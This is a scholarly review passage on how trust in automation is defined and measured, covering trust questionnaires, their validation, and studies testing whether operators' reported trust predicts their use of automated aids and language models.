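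Engineers who only want an operational definition of trust can largely set betrayal aside. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust. Inductive trust is the expectation that something will behave as it has before. Social trust treats the machine as having goals of its own. Moral trust rests on a shared sense of rights and obligations. Betrayal in Baier's sense belongs mainly with moral trust, while most talk of trusting machines is about inductive trust.

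### Four hard cases

The definitions lead to different conclusions when an operator's feelings, behaviour and results do not match. In the table, the attitude definition is Lee and See's, and the behaviour definition equates trust with using the automation. The operator uses the system in every case.

| Case | Task-based definition | Attitude definition | Behaviour definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fears a system that helps her | She trusts it | She does not trust it | She trusts it |
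| She loves a system that harms her work | She does not trust it | She trusts it | She trusts it |
| The system has helped her only by luck | She trusts it only if the luck will last | She trusts it if she expects more help | She trusts it |
| Her employer makes her use the system | She trusts it if it helps | It depends on what she expects | She trusts it, unless only free choices count |

Suppose the operator dreads the aid because an earlier model misled her, but she still clears faults sooner with it. It sounds wrong to say that she trusts it, though Stout accepts a similar claim about a climber who has nothing else to hold and grabs her partner's hand while doubting that he will keep his grip. Stout would say that the climber's action is one of trust even though her attitude is one of distrust. The operator's fear leads her to make extra checks, which reduce the aid's support by taking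 time but may increase it by catching errors. If she were frightened enough to leave the aid switched off, its support would fall to about zero, and she would count as not trusting it under all three definitions.

Suppose the operator likes the aid and its fluent explanations, and acts on whatever it displays. It sends technicians to the wrong valve so often that she would do better without it. Most people would say that she trusts it too much. On the task-based definition, she doesn't trust it at all, and nobody can trust a system that makes their work worse. This is the definition's most serious problem, because research on misuse depends on the idea of misplaced trust. Engineers can still report high confidence and negative support, but they then need a separate word for the confidence, and "trust" is the obvious one.

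A defective aid might always display "blocked filter" in a plant where blocked filters cause 40 per cent of pressure faults. If the aid saves 20 minutes when it is right and wastes 30 when it is wrong, its support is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30, or −10 minutes per fault. There is about a one-in-sixteen chance that the first three faults will all be blocked filters. If they are, the operator will have saved an hour and may well expect the aid to keep saving time. The task-based definition handles this case well because it measures support by expected value, which three lucky results do not change.

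Lasting luck is more awkward for the task-based definition. If a bad supplier pushes blocked filters up to 90 per cent of faults, the same aid saves an average of 15 minutes per fault without being able to diagnose anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* attributes to Baier the view that trusting people means relying on them to act out of good will, not just "any old way". An aid has no will, but an operator could reasonably refuse to trust one that was right for no good reason. The task-based definition gives her no grounds to refuse until the plant changes supplier and support turns negative, and an evaluator who looked only at results would have no warning that this could happen.

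Baier imagines shoppers who keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned some of it, because they have nowhere else to go. They rely on the shop without trusting it. Equating trust with use would wrongly count them as trusting the shop, while a definition that counts only free choices can't be applied to people who have no choice. The task-based definition still applies when operators are required to use an aid, because comparing work with the aid to work without it makes sense even if the rules forbid working without it. This comparison is useful to a manager reviewing the rule, since required use is no evidence that the aid helps.

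Calling the benefit trust causes a problem in this case even for people who want only an operational definition. A company could impose a system, find that output had risen, and announce that its staff trusted the system while they were still objecting to it. Engineers who had agreed on the operational definition would know what the announcement meant, but almost everyone else would take it as a report of what the staff thought. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* draws attention to differences of power like the one between this company and its staff, and argues that standards and audits alone cannot impose trust.

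## Trust as reported confidence and how it is measured

Researchers have to ask staff whether they trust a system that their employer has imposed on them, usually with a questionnaire that gives each person a score for reported trust. The score depends partly on the questionnaire, and two well-known ones can lead to different conclusions about the same people using the same machine.

### Items, scores and validation

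A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, such as "I am confident in the system". The respondent marks how well each one describes her view, often from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some items are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", so the researcher reverses those answers, which on a 1 to 7 scale means subtracting them from 8. If a control-room operator marks 6 for confidence and 3 for wariness, her answers count as 6 and 5. The researcher then adds or averages the answers.

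A trust rating ranks people but does not measure the distance between them. An operator who moves from 2 to 3 may have changed her mind much more than one who moves from 5 to 6. Many researchers average the ratings, but Wei, Bolton and Humphrey (2021), in *The level of measurement of trust in automation*, concluded that they are best treated as ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information. A researcher can then report that most operators rated the new aid above the old one, but not that trust rose by 20 per cent.

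Researchers also have to validate a questionnaire before relying on its scores. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, sets out the usual tests of reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency, for example between one week and the next or between items meant to measure the same thing. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what the researcher intends. Twelve questions about an operator's mood might be reliable, but they would not be a valid measure of her trust in a machine.

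The usual figure for consistency between items is Cronbach's alpha. When all the items have the same spread of answers, it is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.72. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.84, although the individual items are no better. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other.

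### The twelve statements of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed a questionnaire from words related to trust, whereas earlier researchers had based theirs on theories of trust. Their questionnaire has become the most popular measure of its kind in human factors, and most researchers cite the 2000 journal version by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

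The team built the scale in three studies. In the first, seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words, taken from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, were related to trust. They also described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied 38 more words. The team dropped words that most of the students thought irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, and kept 96. In the second study, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. In the third, 30 people compared 30 of the words in all 435 possible pairs and rated how similar the words in each pair were.

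The team then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar things, to sort the words into twelve groups, and wrote a statement for each. Five statements are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, its actions will do harm, the respondent is suspicious of it, and the respondent is wary of it. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Some statements cover many words. For example, "The system is reliable" covers "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love" as well as "reliability".

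None of the participants in these studies used a machine, so the scale is based on how people understand words related to trust. Jian and colleagues called it a proposed scale and said researchers could validate it by making an automated system gradually worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and rated it lower.

The original paper meets 6 of the 13 items on the checklist used by the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that reviews questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction. The paper does not define trust or report any test of the scale's reliability or validity. The reviewers could not tell whether the team had tested the finished statements or only the words they were based on. The checklist covers only the original paper, so the scale may still be reliable and valid, but the evidence for that has to come from later studies.

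None of the twelve statements concerns whether the operator's work goes better with the system than without it, though the one about harm comes closest. Razin and Feigh's definition of trust includes this comparison. They describe trust as a state in which someone else has power over some of a person's goals, and the person believes that she could not achieve those goals "with a better net outcome" on her own. This is close to believing that task support is not negative. An operator could believe this about an aid that she considers neither dependable nor secure, if she thought working alone would be worse.

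### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. In their second study, the more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely they related it to distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. A researcher can therefore reverse the scores on the distrust items and add all the items into one trust score.

But the correlation is between the meanings of words. An operator can be confident about an aid's record with blocked filters and wary of what it will do during start-up, even if "confident" and "wary" are opposites in a dictionary. A total score hides this. With the negative statements reverse-scored, someone who marks 4 for all twelve statements scores 48 and someone who marks 6 for all of them scores 52, although the first has no strong views and the second finds the system both highly dependable and highly deceptive.

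Later researchers tested the claim on people who had used a machine. Their method, factor analysis, identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. If trust and distrust were opposites, all twelve answers should move together once the scores for the negative statements were reversed. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies with 91 participants. The answers formed two groups, one for the negative statements and one for the positive. The groups were related but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.56. Spain, Bustamante and Bliss had found the same division in 2008 among 60 students.

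This is good evidence against adding up all twelve answers without checking, but weaker evidence that distrust is a separate state of mind. All five distrust items are negative statements, and they come first on the form. People often answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject, so the wording or the order could have produced some of the division. Wright and colleagues describe the fit of the two-factor model as good. The goodness-of-fit test they report counts against an exact fit, but such tests often reject a model over small discrepancies.

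Wright and colleagues re-analysed an experiment with 20 participants and found that scoring trust and distrust separately can change the result. An automated agent helped people identify potential threats, and in one version the person had to complete the agent's missing reasoning. The combined score was clearly lower for this version than for one in which the agent completed the reasoning itself. When trust and distrust were scored separately, the fall in trust was only marginally significant and distrust did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues recommend separate scores, but here the combined score was more sensitive because it added a small fall in trust to a small rise in distrust. The lower combined score may also have had little to do with doubts about the agent, since completing the reasoning gave people extra work.

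Separate trust and distrust scores were more useful for studying how ratings related to the agent's perceived reliability. People who thought the agent made more mistakes gave lower trust ratings in all four versions of the experiment, but their distrust ratings were significantly related to perceived mistakes in only one. A combined score would mix answers that reflect perceived reliability with answers that mostly reflect something else.

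The scale's first six positive items are also nearly redundant. In the Army data, the correlations between them ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, whereas Razin and Feigh recommend an average between 0.15 and 0.50. Once an operator has rated the system as dependable, her rating of its reliability adds almost nothing. The last item, about familiarity, fits poorly with the rest. Jian and colleagues kept the word "familiarity" because older questionnaires included it, even though students in their first study had rated it as unrelated to trust. People in their second study did put it among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems. But an operator can also become familiar with a machine through its repeated failures.

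Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the survey produces ratings skewed towards the positive end. A score slightly above the middle is therefore not reliable evidence that operators slightly favour a system. The bias matters less when researchers use the survey to compare two systems, since it probably affects both scores similarly.

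People can also fill in questionnaires carelessly. Wright and colleagues removed 101 of their initial 604 questionnaires. Some were incomplete, and some came from stand-ins for missing participants. Others had the same answer for every item, had contradictory answers, or were completed in less than six seconds. Participants in one of the studies were due to complete the questionnaire 22 times.

### A scale built on Lee and See

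Chancey and colleagues based their 2017 scale on Lee and See's theory that trust rests on performance, process and purpose. To measure these, they adapted items from an earlier questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, using those on perceived reliability for performance, understandability for process and faith for purpose. A low process score is easier to act on than a low score on the Jian scale, because it shows that operators don't understand how the aid works, and an engineer can then improve the aid's explanations or the operators' training.

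The scale is highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.97 overall and between 0.91 and 0.96 for its three parts. By Razin and Feigh's standard, the overall alpha and the highest of the three parts' alphas are high enough that some items may be redundant.

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Chancey and Jian scales directly in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. They combined four experiments in which a total of 129 students monitored an aircraft in a simple flight simulator with the help of an imperfect alarm, and rated the alarm on both scales several times. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping that researchers specify in advance, and the multilevel version separates differences between people from changes in one person's ratings over time.

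Each scale had the expected parts, but the two were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, while its distrust items predicted none. Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers who base an argument on Lee and See's theory should not test it with the Jian scale.

The scales also gave different results within single experiments. In one, people with three tasks rated the alarm higher on the Jian scale than people with two, but the two groups' ratings on the Chancey scale were about the same. In another, a heavier workload affected ratings on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. If two laboratories disagree about whether a design increases trust, it may be because they used different questionnaires.

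Chancey co-wrote the paper, and all the participants were students at one university using one kind of simple alarm. The result needs repeating elsewhere, with more complex machines and by researchers who did not develop either scale. Even so, the comparison is unusually direct because the same people rated the same alarm on both scales.

Razin and Feigh are more optimistic, concluding that a consensus on how people think about trust in technology is emerging. They selected the most cited and best-validated questionnaires, matched up different names for similar factors, and combined the statistical models from experiments that had measured several factors. Their conclusion can be reconciled with what Yamani and colleagues found, because two questionnaires may cover different parts of the same structure and so be only weakly related. But engineers choosing a questionnaire still need to know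 which part it covers. A meta-analysis of questionnaires also compares answers only with other answers, so it cannot show that they match anything else.

Trust scores are harder to compare when researchers write their own questionnaires or change existing ones. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods, notes that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questions without validating them. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the Trust in Automated* (2025), researchers can easily invalidate an existing scale by altering its components. Replacing "the system" with "the robot", for example, may affect answers because people may more readily see a robot than a pump controller as underhanded. Dropping an item or changing the number of points on the scale also makes the new scores hard to compare with older ones.

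Using an unaltered scale in a new setting can also cause problems. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that surveys written to measure trust in people or in automation may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. For example, if an operator works with three software agents and trusts only two of them, her answers about "the system" are hard to interpret.

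### What moves the ratings

A trust questionnaire is useful only if its scores change for the right reasons. In Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments, people supervised a simulated process plant and rated their trust in its automation. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component or other systems.

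The plant's operators may have been reasonable. A harmless fault may show that the controller is likely to do harm later, and two functions of one component may well share a cause of failure. The operators may also have been reacting to the surprise. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes research in which people who already knew a system's limitations gave largely the same ratings after it made an error. If an operator knows that her aid often misreads one old sensor, she learns nothing new from another wrong reading of it. In either case, a fall in reported trust does not show that the automation has become less helpful.

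Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*, tracked how trust ratings changed from one decision to the next. Their 75 participants studied a series of images and later had to pick out the ones they had seen. In each of 40 trials, they made a first choice alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, and then rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final choice was also wrong. It also lowered trust slightly more when the first choice had been right, but this effect was only marginally significant. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the first choice had been wrong. Wrong recommendations changed the ratings more than correct ones did.

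The effect of the final choice looks like a bias, because the recommendation was equally wrong whether or not the participant followed it. But the effects of the first choice are close to what the task-based definition implies they should be. A correct recommendation helps most when the person would otherwise have been wrong, and a wrong one can do harm only when she would otherwise have been right. The participants seem to have been comparing the aid with what they could do alone, perhaps because the experiment made them choose alone first. An operator in a control room rarely gets such a clear comparison, because after following a diagnosis she may never find out what she would have decided without it.

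Ratings can also change when the machine stays the same. In one of the flight-simulator experiments that Yamani and colleagues re-analysed, the alarm was always 70 per cent reliable, but people reported less trust in it when a separate task, tracking a target with a joystick, became harder. Their ratings of its performance and process fell, but their ratings of its purpose did not. The alarm may have been more useful to them when they were busy, because they had less time to watch the gauges themselves. If so, reported trust fell while the alarm's support for the task increased, but ratings alone cannot establish whether this happened.

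### The charge that trust is a folk model

Some critics object to the concept of trust itself rather than to the questionnaires. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors research relies too much on everyday ideas about the mind that researchers treat as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, the supposed state of mind of operators who fail to monitor reliable automation. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were not developed for.

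The first complaint applies well to the *Royal Majesty*, since saying that its officers trusted the automated bridge too much may only relabel their failure to check the ship's position. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain mental states and more to the characteristics of people's performance. The task-based definition also shifts attention toward performance, but it keeps the word "trust".

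Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that many experiments support all three concepts, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that the concepts are different from performance and help to explain it. Suppose two operators miss the same fault, one because she is overloaded and the other because she is sure the aid will catch it. The first needs fewer tasks and the second needs to learn where the aid fails, but a record of their performance would show only that both missed the fault.

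The reply is convincing for trust as researchers study it in experiments. Muir and Moray's test, for example, contradicted Muir's own prediction about the order in which trust develops, which could not have happened if the concept were unfalsifiable. The Chancey scale also partly addresses the complaint about labels, because it divides trust into parts that researchers can measure separately.

Dekker and Hollnagel are still right about many explanations of accidents, in which an investigator infers someone's trust from the same behaviour that the trust is supposed to explain. The weak relation between the two scales also gives their second complaint some support, because if a prediction about trust fails on one scale, its defenders can say that the other measures real trust. Researchers can prevent this by naming the scale in advance and saying what result would count against their prediction.

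### What operators can report

Asking operators about an aid can reveal things that performance data do not show. An engineer can ask what they expect of the aid before they have used it, when there are no results yet. Their answers can show that they think it was built for a different kind of plant, or that they have no idea how it reaches a diagnosis. They can also reveal fears about events that have not happened. After ten months without a serious fault, a control room's records may look the same whether its operators are comfortable with the aid or dread the first such fault.

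*Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that accurate measures of trust can put people's behaviour in context. Even if reported trust is a poor predictor of what people will do, it can help explain what they have already done. For example, the *Royal Majesty*'s track on a chart shows where the ship went, but investigators needed the second officer's testimony to understand why he falsely reported a buoy. They still have to treat such accounts with caution, since people may misremember their reasons or want to protect themselves.

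A questionnaire with fixed statements is better at detecting a worry than explaining it. An operator who marks 6 for "I am wary of the system" may have seen the aid fail, or may have heard that the company plans to replace her with it. Engineers could fix only the first problem, and they would have to ask her which it was.

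## How far reported trust predicts use

Several laboratory studies have found that people use automation more when they report more trust in it, but the link is loose, and some studies have found none. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, call the link probabilistic because trust makes use more likely but does not guarantee it. They also point out that some researchers measure trust as the share of a machine's predictions that people follow. Trust is bound to predict use in such a study because the two are the same measurement.

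### Trust minus self-confidence

The best-known model of how trust affects use comes from Lee and Moray's *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994). In this model, operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and to take manual control when the reverse is true.

The evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Participants could run each part of the plant automatically or by hand and could switch between the two. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee and Moray compared these ratings with how much each participant used automatic control. In slightly simplified form, their model is:

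U(t) = φU(t − 1) + A(T − C) + B + error

U(t) is the percentage of the current run that the operator spends in automatic control, and U(t − 1) is the percentage in the run before. T is her trust, C is her self-confidence, and B is her personal leaning towards automatic or manual control. The weight φ is how much her past use affects her current use, and A is how much the gap between trust and self-confidence affects it.

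In an invented example, φ is 0.6, A is 5 and B is 10. An operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5, and who used the controller for half of the last run, will use it for half of this one too (30 + 10 + 10). If a fault then cuts her trust to 3, her use falls to 30, 18 and then 11 per cent over the next three runs. Because her use keeps falling after the drop in trust, an evaluator who compared trust and use in a single run would underestimate how much the loss of trust reduced her use.

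The model accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in use, depending on the controller. This is a very good fit, but some of it comes from the terms for past use and personal leaning, which do not measure trust. Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a step on the trust scale equals a step on the self-confidence scale, which is not guaranteed when ratings only rank people.

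Even so, self-confidence explains some puzzling results. Drnec and colleagues call it paradoxical that people in an earlier experiment by Lee and Moray reported high trust but chose manual control. Under the difference model, a skilled operator who trusts the controller may still run the pump herself because she has more confidence in her own control.

A similar pattern appears with generative AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice. Those who asked for advice kept closer to the AI's text when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Of the plans written after advice, 53 per cent were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's text, compared with 5 per cent of the plans from people who had declined advice.

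### Workload, rules, habit and having no alternative

A busy operator may accept help that she would turn down if she had more time. Drnec and colleagues cite studies in which people who reported low trust overused even poor automation, particularly under a heavy workload. The operator's trust has not changed, but she has less time to check the machine or do the job herself.

Rules can stop reported trust from predicting use at all. If everyone at a plant has to use an aid for every fault, there are no differences in use for trust to predict.

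Lee and Moray's model includes habit through a term for past use. An operator who has left a controller on for months may keep leaving it on without considering whether she trusts it. Drnec and colleagues also describe a tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, which often means accepting what the machine displays.

Operators sometimes use imperfect automation because they have no good alternative. In the pasteurisation experiments, participants turned to imperfect automatic control when a fault made the plant too hard to manage by hand. The difference model can account for this, because such a fault should also lower their self-confidence. But the model doesn't apply to an operator whose manual controls have been removed, because she can no longer choose between manual and automatic control.

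People also differ in ways that a trust rating may not measure. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants considered a decision by experts and then discussed it with an AI. Between 38 and 44 per cent of them switched from approving the decision to rejecting it, and the share varied little with the AI's warmth or how far it tailored its replies. Participants who knew more about AI were more likely to side with it against the experts.

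Because so many other factors influence use, trust can easily fail to predict it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between reported trust and use on 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once in a computer simulation: watching system gauges, handling radio communications, keeping a target centred with a joystick, and managing resources. Automation was available for all four. After training, each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate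 in two trials and about 90 per cent in the other two, in random order.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire that measured trait trust, a person's general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the twelve-item Jian scale, which measured state trust, their trust in this system at that moment.

The software logged three kinds of behaviour. Delegation meant switching the automation on without a prompt. Compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell below a set level. Reliance meant how long the automation was on, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning.

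Neither trait trust nor state trust significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. For delegation, the p-values were 0.74 for trait trust and 0.99 for state trust. For compliance they were 0.72 and 0.39, and for reliance both were above 0.48. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong in the data if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.) Aviators with higher trait trust did report higher state trust, but this relation was only just significant, at p = 0.047.

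The type of task made a much clearer difference. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge-watching in 24. Resource management and target tracking need constant adjustment, so delegating them frees the most attention.

The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether busy people use automation more, to save effort, or less, because they feel exposed or out of control.

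Reliance rose more with delegation (coefficient 0.31) than with compliance (0.19). Ranes and colleagues conclude that people leave automation on longer when they chose it themselves. The gap between the coefficients is less than twice its likely standard error, so it could be due to chance. It could also be due to timing, because an aviator can delegate at the start of a trial, whereas a prompt comes only after performance has dropped, when less of the trial remains.

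The aviators used the 70 per cent automation about as much as the 90 per cent version. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both were good enough for people with four tasks to do. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference.

The task score was 1.06 points higher for every additional 10 per cent of the time that the automation was on. However, the aviators chose when to use it rather than being assigned to groups with and without it, so this difference may overstate or understate its benefit. Aviators who were coping well may have had more attention to spare for managing the automation, which would exaggerate its benefit. The prompts encouraged people to switch it on when they were doing badly, which would make its benefit look smaller.

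Workload ratings did not fall as use increased. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept watching the automation after switching it on. The study has no baseline from which to calculate support under the task-based definition, because the aviators never did the tasks with the automation unavailable. The results are still encouraging evidence of support, since quality rose and effort apparently did not.

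### What a null result from 17 people can exclude

Ranes and colleagues describe a "belief-behavior gap" and call reported trust a poor predictor of use. Their data are compatible with that conclusion, but also with a fairly strong link between reported trust and use. They give p-values for the null results but no confidence intervals, which would show how strong a link the data allow.

By a rough calculation, even if trait trust and use had a correlation of exactly zero among the 17 aviators, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.48 to 0.48. With so few people, the researchers would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.4, which is respectable for a questionnaire. They would have needed nearly 50 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

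This calculation counts each aviator once, which is right for trait trust because each aviator completed that questionnaire only once. Each aviator rated state trust four times, which gives more information than a single rating but less than four times as much, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. The researchers also used the total score on the Jian scale, which combines trust and distrust and may have obscured a link with only one of them.

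The study could have missed an effect of trait trust even though it detected effects of task type and workload. Every aviator did all four tasks in all four trials, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior across tasks and workloads many times. For trait trust, they could only compare 17 people with each other. The study does rule out a very tight link, because even 17 people would probably have been enough to show an effect if trust had determined use almost completely.

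### Following a language model's verdicts

A larger study did find a link. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people recruited online to check eight factual claims each with the help of a language model. For each claim, the system displayed a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. Half of the predictions were wrong by design.

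After all eight claims, participants filled in a trust questionnaire. Those who reported more trust had accepted more of the AI's predictions, with a correlation of 0.425. Squaring the correlation shows that trust can account for about 18 per cent of the variation in use. The rest comes from other factors, such as a participant's knowledge of the subject, or from chance. With 208 people, the true correlation probably lies between about 0.31 and 0.53. The Army study could not have ruled out any value below 0.48, so the two results do not conflict.

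Participants rated their trust after deciding, which weakens the case that trust predicted use. Someone who had accepted seven predictions out of eight may have concluded that she must trust the system. The questionnaire asked about intentions as well as beliefs. Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the study with the same figures in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but calls the questionnaire answers "subjective reliance" instead of trust. On that reading, the correlation shows that people can report fairly well how much they relied on the system, which is less surprising.

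The results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The overall correlation between trust and agreement with the AI is positive (0.425), but the correlations within the three groups, each shown a different kind of explanation, are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar levels of trust and of use, so combining them could not produce a clearly positive correlation. The three figures average −0.29, exactly the correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the *evidence*, so they may belong to that result and have been put in the wrong sentence. The overall figure fits what participants wrote about their decisions, but it needs confirming from the raw data.

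The setting also made it easier to find a link between reported trust and use. In an early version of the task, participants judged the claim itself, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question to make participants consider whether to use the AI's prediction, a choice that most operators never face so explicitly.

### Signallers at work and students at night

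Few studies have compared trust and use among people doing their own jobs. One field study did so in four British rail signalling centres, where an automatic system sets the routes for trains and signallers step in when they disagree with it. An observer watched 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, in 90-minute sessions. Every five seconds she noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system, including one saying that they trusted it.

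Signallers left the automation on in 23 of the 24 sessions, so this measure of use left almost no variation for trust to explain. Interventions varied much more, from 1 to 19 per cent of a session. Signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, reported more trust than those who intervened most. They were also more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups rated its competence similarly, perhaps because everyone agreed that it performed well in normal running.

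This result is more realistic than any from a simulator, but it comes from only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared the groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, which made 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance, and nine did. The link is probably real, but its size is uncertain. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on trouble-free days, intervened far more on one day than on the other. He had filled in only one questionnaire, and no single score could have predicted both days.

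The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, and they explained why. One called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Another knew it made mistakes but liked being able to check things without being judged, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise. The paper concludes that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access, anonymity and the fear of embarrassment.

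That account is plausible for these eight computer science students, but they are too few to show that trust and reliance are independent in general. The researchers also recorded what the students said they preferred and did, rather than logging what they used.

Lee and Moray's model can explain part of the result. A student who doubts the AI's mathematics may doubt her own even more, and the model then predicts that she will use the AI heavily despite her low trust. The model doesn't include a third option that is socially uncomfortable, such as asking a teaching assistant. A university that wanted students to rely less on AI might do better to offer anonymous help at night than to lower their trust in AI.

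### Studying decisions instead of trust

Because trust and use are only loosely linked, Drnec and colleagues propose that researchers who want to prevent misuse and disuse should study the decision an operator makes just before she uses or overrides the automation. Even a perfect moment-to-moment measure of her trust would not show what she was about to do, and it may be too late to help once she has acted.

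Skin conductance, heart rate, gaze and electrical activity in the brain all change as people weigh risks and rewards before a decision. Under one proposal, a computer that could recognise these changes might predict that an operator was about to override a correct diagnosis and warn her in time.

Drnec and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an operator's decision from brain activity is still far off. The electrical signals that portable equipment can record come only a few hundred milliseconds before the decision, which leaves almost no time for a warning. Brain scanners have detected signs of a choice as much as seven seconds ahead, but the person has to lie still in the scanner, and the choices in those experiments were trivial, such as pressing a left or right button. Neural measures of trust are no more mature, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes them as somewhat exploratory.

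The proposal also keeps more of the idea of trust than it first appears to. In the decisions Drnec and colleagues describe, the operator compares the value she expects from relying on the automation with the value she expects from working by hand. Her expectation that the automation will do well is close to what Lee and See call trust, and the comparison is similar to the one Lee and Moray describe. Drnec and colleagues accept that trust exists and can influence decisions, but they consider it too complex to be of immediate use in managing behaviour.

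A trust questionnaire is little help to a system that has to intervene within seconds. Designers usually have more time. If operators keep rejecting the automation's correct diagnoses, asking them about their trust and self-confidence can help show why.

Before the computer warns an operator not to override the aid, it also has to estimate whether overriding would make the work go worse, because predicting a decision doesn't show whether the decision is good.

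### Use that harms the work

Reported trust is an uncertain guide to use, so an evaluator might count use directly. To learn whether the automation helps, she also needs to know whether it was right when operators followed it. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants accepted 73 per cent of the correct predictions but also 36 per cent of the wrong ones, so about a third of the predictions they accepted were wrong. A simple count of use would not separate these from the correct ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records "detrimental adherence", which means following the AI when it is wrong, separately from adherence in general.

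Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. People with access to the advice were also more confident in their answers. In a control room, an operator who admits that she does not know the cause of a fault will probably call a colleague. If a wrong diagnosis from the aid stops her from calling, the record will include her use of the aid but not the call she would have made.

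More use of an aid can mean more harm, so use is not a reliable measure of an aid's success. The defective aid that always displays "blocked filter" wasted an average of 10 minutes per fault. An operator who follows it for all of 100 faults loses 1,000 minutes, while a colleague who follows it for a random half of them loses 500.

Few researchers compare performance with automation to performance without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts only about five studies that measured how AI advice changed accuracy compared with no advice. Low use can be as misleading about automation's value as high use; for example, a reactor's automatic shutdown may operate once in ten years and still be the most valuable automation in the building.

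## When relying on automation helps the task

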